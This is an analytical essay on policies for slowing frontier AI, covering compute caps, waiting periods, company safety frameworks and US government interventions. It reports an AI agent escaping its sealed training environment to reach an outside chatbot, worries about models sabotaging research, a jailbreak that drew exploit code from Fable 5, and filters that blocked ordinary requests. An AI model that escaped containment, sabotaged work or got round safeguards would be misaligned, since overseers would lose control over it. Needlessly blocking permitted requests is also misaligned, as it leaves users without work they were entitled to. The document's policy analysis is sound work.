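Computing power is easier to count. The August proposal would require a company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. A company with a million chips could therefore use no more than 50,000 of them to make its models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the totals. The company could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data, because it could use either to pass off research as sales. Unlike a release condition, this rule would give companies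 a strong reason to make their models available.

Auditors would also have to stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work. To discourage this, the project would make companies publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25% for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But publication might also discourage useful safety experiments that would reveal how a company's best models work. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

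How much a cap on computing power would slow progress depends on whether AI researchers need more computing power to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. The model assumes that new methods come from experiments that use computing power, so it excludes a feedback loop driven by better software alone. If AI systems could find large improvements with few experiments, a cap would slow progress less.

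### The case for capability thresholds

Amodei's checkpoints would stop a model at a capability threshold until its safeguards caught up, which would give the developer a reason to fix a dangerous model. Under a fixed cap, a company that caught its model sabotaging research would gain no computing power by withdrawing it. The cap also would not reward a company for choosing a less efficient design that people could understand better.

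The AI Futures Project accepted both criticisms in August. It added that a constant cap provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research.

Threshold rules also do less harm if the danger never arrives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, think that progress towards automated AI research is real. They are less sure how much it will speed up capabilities or cause severe risks, and whether slowing down would be worthwhile. IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers or making further automation safer. The AI Futures Project's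 cap would move resources to much the same places, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether to wait until a company crosses a threshold.

Waiting is risky if nobody can tell when a company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic set its own threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's researchers also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold. The 95% confidence interval in METR's later analysis ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so careful people could have disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

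Better measurement might narrow that range, and a regulator could leave a margin for error by acting before a company reached the threshold. But developers control most of the evidence. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size. A cap would avoid some of these arguments but would also slow harmless research. A cap and thresholds could be used together, and Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use, because he trusts companies even less than the government to judge their own risks.

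### Waiting before a model can help build the next

A waiting period limits internal use directly. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so researchers can study the new model and use it to strengthen the company's defences during the wait.

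The AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. That would delay when a model capable of sabotaging research could try to shape its successor. Customers would probably also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would give the public more time to adapt.

Lifland used the project's forecasting model to estimate how much several delays would postpone two milestones: an AI system that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

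| Delay | Main assumption | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for each model | Begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days for each model | Continues throughout the period when AI increasingly automates AI research | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
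| Six weeks, for one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days later, for dangerous capabilities generally | No separate estimate |

These are medians from wide distributions. Lifland calls the assumption about incremental improvements generous, so a law that covered only big jumps would probably achieve less. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The results depend on how quickly AI automates research, which forecasters dispute. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of full automation in 2027 below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

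The six-week delay Anthropic imposed on its next model is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has a much smaller modelled effect. An invented example helps explain why. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 14-day wait, the staff use the old model and do work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 9.3 days with the new one, so the company loses about 4.7 days of progress. If it waits after each of six new models, it loses 28 days.

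By the same reasoning, a single six-week delay to one model would set progress back by 42 − 42 ÷ 1.5 = 14 days. Three 14-day waits would cause the same loss, and every later wait would add to it. In practice, the single delay would probably set progress back by less than 14 days, because researchers could spend the six weeks finding better methods for the postponed run and improving existing models through further training.

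Repeated waits also delay research more if each new model brings a larger improvement. If a new model made research three times as fast as its predecessor did, a 14-day wait would set research back 9.3 days instead of 4.7. If the new model made research no faster, the wait would not set it back. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, although they might still object to the paperwork.

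### What counts as a new model, and who checks

Developers often improve models in small steps, which makes a rule about "significantly greater capabilities" easy to dispute. Suppose a model must wait if it scores at least 5 points higher than an earlier one, and a company gains 1 point with each weekly update. If the regulator compares each update with the previous week's, no update has to wait, even after the company has gained 52 points in a year. If the regulator compares each update with the last model that completed a wait, the fifth update has to wait.

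Any such score could be disputed, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version uses dates instead. Companies would have to wait nine months after a model's training ended before using it for AI research, however small its improvement over earlier models. This rule would be harder to evade, but it would also delay minor fixes, and regulators would still have to decide when a continually updated model had finished training.

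Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was complying. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, criticises Anthropic for not saying whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs use the new model. The company also decides what qualifies for the safety exemption, and some research serves more than safety. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and better at building its successor.

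Auditors inside the company could inspect its records and sample what staff ask the new model to do. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, and would drop the exemption for safety work if companies abused it. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, who may notice violations that auditors miss. But auditors need wide access, and thezvi notes that companies have given outside evaluators less than "employee-like access" seemed to promise, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Caps on research computing depend on the same access, though auditors could more easily agree on a number of chips than on the purpose of a conversation.

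### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances. They learn from American models' outputs, buy training material after it becomes cheaper, and may steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. However, evidence on how much China gains from copying is scarce, and new defences against copying may already have changed that amount.

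Delaying public releases would probably preserve the American lead better, since American companies could keep improving their models while competitors had fewer new ones to learn from. For people worried about self-improving AI, that is also the weakness of release delays, because capabilities would keep growing at the same pace inside the companies.

If a company had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research but released it during that time, a Chinese developer might use it for such research before the company could. Lawmakers could delay the release too, or require the company to block foreign developers, but determined users already get around such blocks through resellers.

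The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. The modelled effects of Amodei's waiting period, at most about five months, would fit within that year. Lifland nevertheless thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

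## Have companies kept the conditions they set themselves?

Anthropic imposed the 14-day wait and the postponed training run on itself. American developers also wrote most of the other conditions they now work under, and they can change those conditions and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Since 2019 they have held back some models at a real disadvantage to themselves, but they have also dropped promises that had become hard to keep.

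### What the frameworks require now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four capability thresholds. A model reaches one if it could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, stand in for the rare experts who could design new ones, sabotage organisations that rely on it heavily, or dramatically speed up research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what the whole industry should do. The industry standard calls for a strong argument, much like a safety case, that the danger is contained, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

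The duties Anthropic does accept mostly concern reports. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and analyse a new model's risks when it releases one significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish. Its staff can therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn of the increased risks.

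Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep itself accountable. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

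OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear when the group must do so. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

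Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. Google's own governance bodies judge the safety case, and Google can change the framework.

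California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and explained that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company that broke a promise in the more demanding document might therefore pay no fine.

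### How the promises to pause changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

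Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. It would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it removed the commitment.

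Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained before it continues, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Because American developers are so close together, this promise would probably cause a delay of a few months at most. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then catch up with their safeguards, but this promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument. In other situations, the company would "strongly consider" pausing.

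Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that a unilateral promise to stop no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his logic but points out that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The essay concedes that this does not prove money caused the change, and Anthropic itself cites competition.

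Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, argued for the rewrite and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another.

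Anthropic had loosened smaller conditions before. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists requirements that it missed in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and did not build the required safety margin into its tests in one area. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, but when a company loosens its own rule, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or excusing itself from a good rule.

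Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, in April and July. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly does much to explain. In Anthropic's example, if models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold corresponds to roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Since July, a large contribution from AI has not been enough if it only keeps the pace steady. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, and AI keeps it at the usual speed, AI has doubled the pace but Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. The company reasoned that a steady trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

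OpenAI's conditions have also become more flexible. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one whose risk remained above "high". *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. These limits make the permission narrower than Anthropic's later change, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, praises the new text for covering misalignment during internal use but objects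 that OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google's first framework, from May 2024, called for holding back deployment or development, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Within about a year, all three companies had made their conditions depend partly on what their rivals did.

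### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which uses 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, it records a score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning.

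Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

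The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to show later that a company took too much.

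Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The scoring also required judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier proposal by one of the team. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy that still contained the promise to pause, which the company removed about two months after the study.

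### Cases from 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers usually published such models at once, so its concern about misuse probably delayed the full release by about nine months. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it was not selling GPT-2. The delay protected people only until someone else built an equivalent model, which two graduate students did in August.

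Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint safety board to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed the account. If the report is right, the approval requirement did not delay the test, and the public found out more than a year later.

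In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had still not defined the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that the current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level, but that policy did not include the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had originally promised.

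According to Anthropic's changelog, the company decided to drop the promise in March 2025, less than two months before the release. Eight days before the release, it also narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

The promise to define the fourth level did not delay Opus 4. The third level probably changed how Anthropic released the model, because the policy called for stronger security and measures against biological misuse, such as filters on dangerous requests. Anthropic might have added some of these without a written policy, but it says the policy made it prioritise work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial projects. This is believable, though the only evidence for it comes from people who work for Anthropic.

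### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although its safety policy did not clearly require this. Mythos was dangerous because of its cyberattack abilities, and none of the four thresholds in the policy's July version concerns cyberattacks. The clearest example of a company holding back a finished model therefore resulted more from its managers' judgement than from their published framework.

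In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone, under the name Fable 5, with added filters for cybersecurity, biology and the development of frontier AI. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the filters interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests and passed them to a weaker model. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. By November the company had cut blocked requests by about 55% between two versions of Fable, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Direct access to Mythos, which had looser restrictions, still required vetting.

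Without its concerns about misuse, Anthropic could have tried to sell Mythos to everyone in April. A shortage of computing power might have stopped it, since the model is expensive to run, and Anthropic warned in June that it might remove Fable from ordinary subscriptions if demand was too high. But a company short only of chips would more likely have charged a high price or limited each customer's use. It would have had little reason to select customers by their intended use or to build filters that annoyed paying users. The government also refused to let Anthropic widen access, so the company did not choose all of the delay.

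Amodei has named the delay to Mythos as one of several choices that cost Anthropic money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

### OpenAI's pauses

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Later that month, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

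OpenAI might have tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in in July even without a framework. But Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI still applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work, and after August 7 it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, as Help Net Security reported. These measures followed the assessment of Astra's abilities, which suggests that the threshold had some effect of its own.

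Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It continued the Astra work that met its new standards. OpenAI could argue that those standards were the specification the framework required, and that in August it had only a preliminary result. Since OpenAI wrote the standards and decided that they were adequate, an outsider cannot tell from the text whether it met the framework's condition.

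OpenAI paused training a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after an AI agent it was training in a supposedly sealed environment reached an outside chatbot over the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside world. The company resumed training without internet access and built an offline collection of web pages for its models to practise on. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but has not specified what those safeguards would be.

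OpenAI lost 11 days of frontier training to this pause, which led to real repairs. Published thresholds seem to have had little to do with the pause. A second escape within three months put the company at risk of lawsuits and new laws, and most companies would stop a machine that had just broken into someone else's property. The permanent changes are more impressive than the pause because OpenAI will keep paying for them after the publicity has faded.

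OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached "Critical" and would need stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised that government agencies and independent safety organisations would test the model before release. OpenAI later released it as GPT-6 Astra. The company had not promised to wait for the testers' approval, so it could keep its promise and release the model even if they had too little time or access to reach a conclusion.

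The company also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On November 17 it launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI may have given up a valuable product for weeks, or it may have skipped GPT-6.1 because a better version was nearly finished, as other software companies do. Outsiders could rule out the second explanation only if they knew the planned launch date and which standard GPT-6.1 had failed.

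### Anthropic's postponed training run

When Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was not repairing damage from an escape, so its delay looks more voluntary. It is also harder to check, because companies rarely publish when they plan to start training a model, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word that this run would have begun in November. Late chips, unfinished data or a disappointing trial run can also delay training by six weeks, and a company could present any such delay as caution.

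Investors can sue over misleading statements in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in the autumn. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A company that slows down alone after saying this may be accepting a disadvantage that it had warned it would not accept. But the delay may also have been too small to matter to investors, which would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days.

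By November 10, Anthropic had changed the wording in its prospectus on its threshold for automated research from "may imminently meet" to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed matching safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that met this threshold. Under the 2026 policy, it must get an outside review if its public risk report omits important information, and its two promises about competitors may apply. Neither promise requires a pause if a rival is close behind with weaker safeguards. So Anthropic crossed its most important threshold about nine months after it removed the old commitment, and was then free to decide whether to delay and for how long.

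Anthropic also judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls this hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic, published a few days earlier. That estimate concerned a slightly stronger internal model, which may have crossed the threshold while Mythos 5.2 fell just short. thezvi also complains that Anthropic does not specify what result would have counted as crossing the threshold for biological weapons.

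Amodei also announced at the same time that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the training delay, because they will see whether a new model goes on sale. But to judge whether the filters have improved enough, they would need Anthropic to publish a target before meeting it.

### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and stop

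Someone inside the company could check the original date of a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models and training methods are producing good behaviour. Amodei considers this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

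Anthropic gave six METR employees such access in October. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to admit staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can matter a lot, as they did in METR's study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. But without revealing secrets, an evaluator could still report simple facts, such as whether Anthropic's October plans had the training run starting in November, or whether staff used a new model for research during its 14-day wait.

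None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors work for regulators that can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. Embedded evaluators can only report problems to the company and then the public, and because they need continued access, they have a reason to be careful about what they criticize.

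The outside reviewers in Anthropic's safety policy have a similar role, but they work from a report instead of inside the company. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. The company asks for their public comments within 30 days of sending them the report. The chief executive has usually approved the report by then, so a critical review would more often embarrass Anthropic after a decision than change the decision beforehand.

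Employees may be better placed to object in time. Since July, however, Anthropic has had to share its complete risk reports with only 200 of them, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Other regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change to protect sensitive information.

### Restraint, rewriting and ordinary delay

| Case | What the company gave up or changed | Other possible explanation | Judgement |
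|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | About nine months before full publication | Little money at stake | Restraint |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Nothing, if the report is right | None needed | Condition ignored |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Added third-level protections, but dropped the promise about the fourth level | Some protections might have come anyway | Some restraint; one condition rewritten |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Freedom to relax safeguards | Correcting a rigid rule | Rewritten because of competition |
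| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Removed the promise | A lone pause might not improve safety | Rewritten because of competition |
| Mythos, 2026 | About two months of general sales, and some sales after that | Too few chips; government refusal | Restraint, mostly outside the written policy |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Two weeks of training and continuing security costs | The Hugging Face break-in | Restraint, partly because of the framework |
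| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | 11 days of training and internet access | Fear of lawsuits and regulation | Restraint after an incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One version of a product | A better version was nearly ready | Cannot be told apart from ordinary delay |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 2026 | At least six weeks | Scheduling problems | Cannot be told apart from ordinary delay |

The companies have been most willing to hold back when the danger was visible and they could expect the delay to end. Anthropic could expect to build filters for Mythos within months, and OpenAI could see which connections it had to close. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it gave up before testing, was different because keeping it might have meant waiting indefinitely for better safety methods while competitors continued.

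Written frameworks had a clearer effect on safeguards than on release dates. They probably led Anthropic to build protections for Opus 4 and OpenAI to put Astra under stricter controls. No case from 2023 onwards clearly shows a company delaying a release for a long time because of its published framework alone.

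## Have government conditions changed what was released?

American officials held back two frontier models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when the Commerce Department intervened. On the day OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, it gave the model to about 20 companies instead. Because outsiders know roughly when customers would otherwise have had these models, the two cases are better evidence of restraint than most delays that companies chose themselves.

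A government condition can delay a release, change the model's safeguards, or stop the release by keeping the model off the market or removing it. The government first stopped the release of Fable 5 and then altered it, so the model left the market and came back with a new filter.

| Federal step in 2026 | Legal basis | Length | Known changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to let more organisations use Mythos, spring | None known | Unclear | None | Delayed |
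| Draft order on review, postponed May 21 | None, since Trump did not sign it | About 90 days proposed | None | No effect |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Presidential order, voluntary for companies | Up to 30 days | None required | Depends on the company |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export control law | 19 days offline | New filter on Fable 5 | Stopped, then altered |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None; a request | 13 days | "Many changes", unspecified | Delayed and probably altered |
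| Framework for testing models, August | Executive Order 14409 | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House Accord, September 29 | None; a voluntary pledge | No waiting period | None required before release | None so far |

### From a refusal to an executive order

In spring 2026 about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that they also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power for so many users. A shortage could have slowed the government's own work with the model, so this second objection had little to do with safety.

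The White House's legal power to refuse was doubtful, as thezvi pointed out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, but Anthropic complied anyway. The refusal delayed access to Mythos but led to no known change in the model. It may have reduced safety, because the organisations waiting for access wanted to find security flaws in their own software before attackers did. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give access to important European firms, which also had to wait.

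The White House then drafted an order on reviewing models before release. On May 21 President Trump postponed signing it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. SiliconANGLE reported that developers would submit certain models at least 90 days before release, but The Washington Times (2026) described a government preview of up to 90 days, which could end early if the review went quickly.

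Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which cut the period to at most 30 days and made it voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access during this period and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

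The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the release to partners and general release, and OpenAI's later delay fell entirely within that period.

The order also disclaims mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only what its section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Companies could therefore decline the voluntary process, but they had no guarantee that agencies would not use those powers against them.

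The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers did not take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

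Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

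The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit could also write it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a criminal who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could still have done the same work with a model the government had not restricted.

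Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor, and the government has not published its own analysis. Officials may also have feared that a small gap in the filters would lead attackers to a larger one. That would be a good reason to shut down a three-day-old model while experts investigated, but a weaker reason to keep it offline for weeks.

The controls changed the product. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the bypass technique that Amazon reported more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic might have fixed the bypass without an order, as software companies routinely do, but it would hardly have withdrawn its best model from all customers in the meantime.

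According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, the shutdown caused major disruption for a narrow repair. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Those promises may affect later releases more than the new filter affects Fable 5.

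Testing before launch did not protect Anthropic from the recall. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government and other groups helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The government then gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to all developers would halt almost all new frontier models.

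On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. The original order had also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but the June 26 letter exempted them for Mythos 5. For two weeks, then, an order meant to keep the models away from foreigners also restricted some internal use, which no other federal measure did.

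### Is using a model an export?

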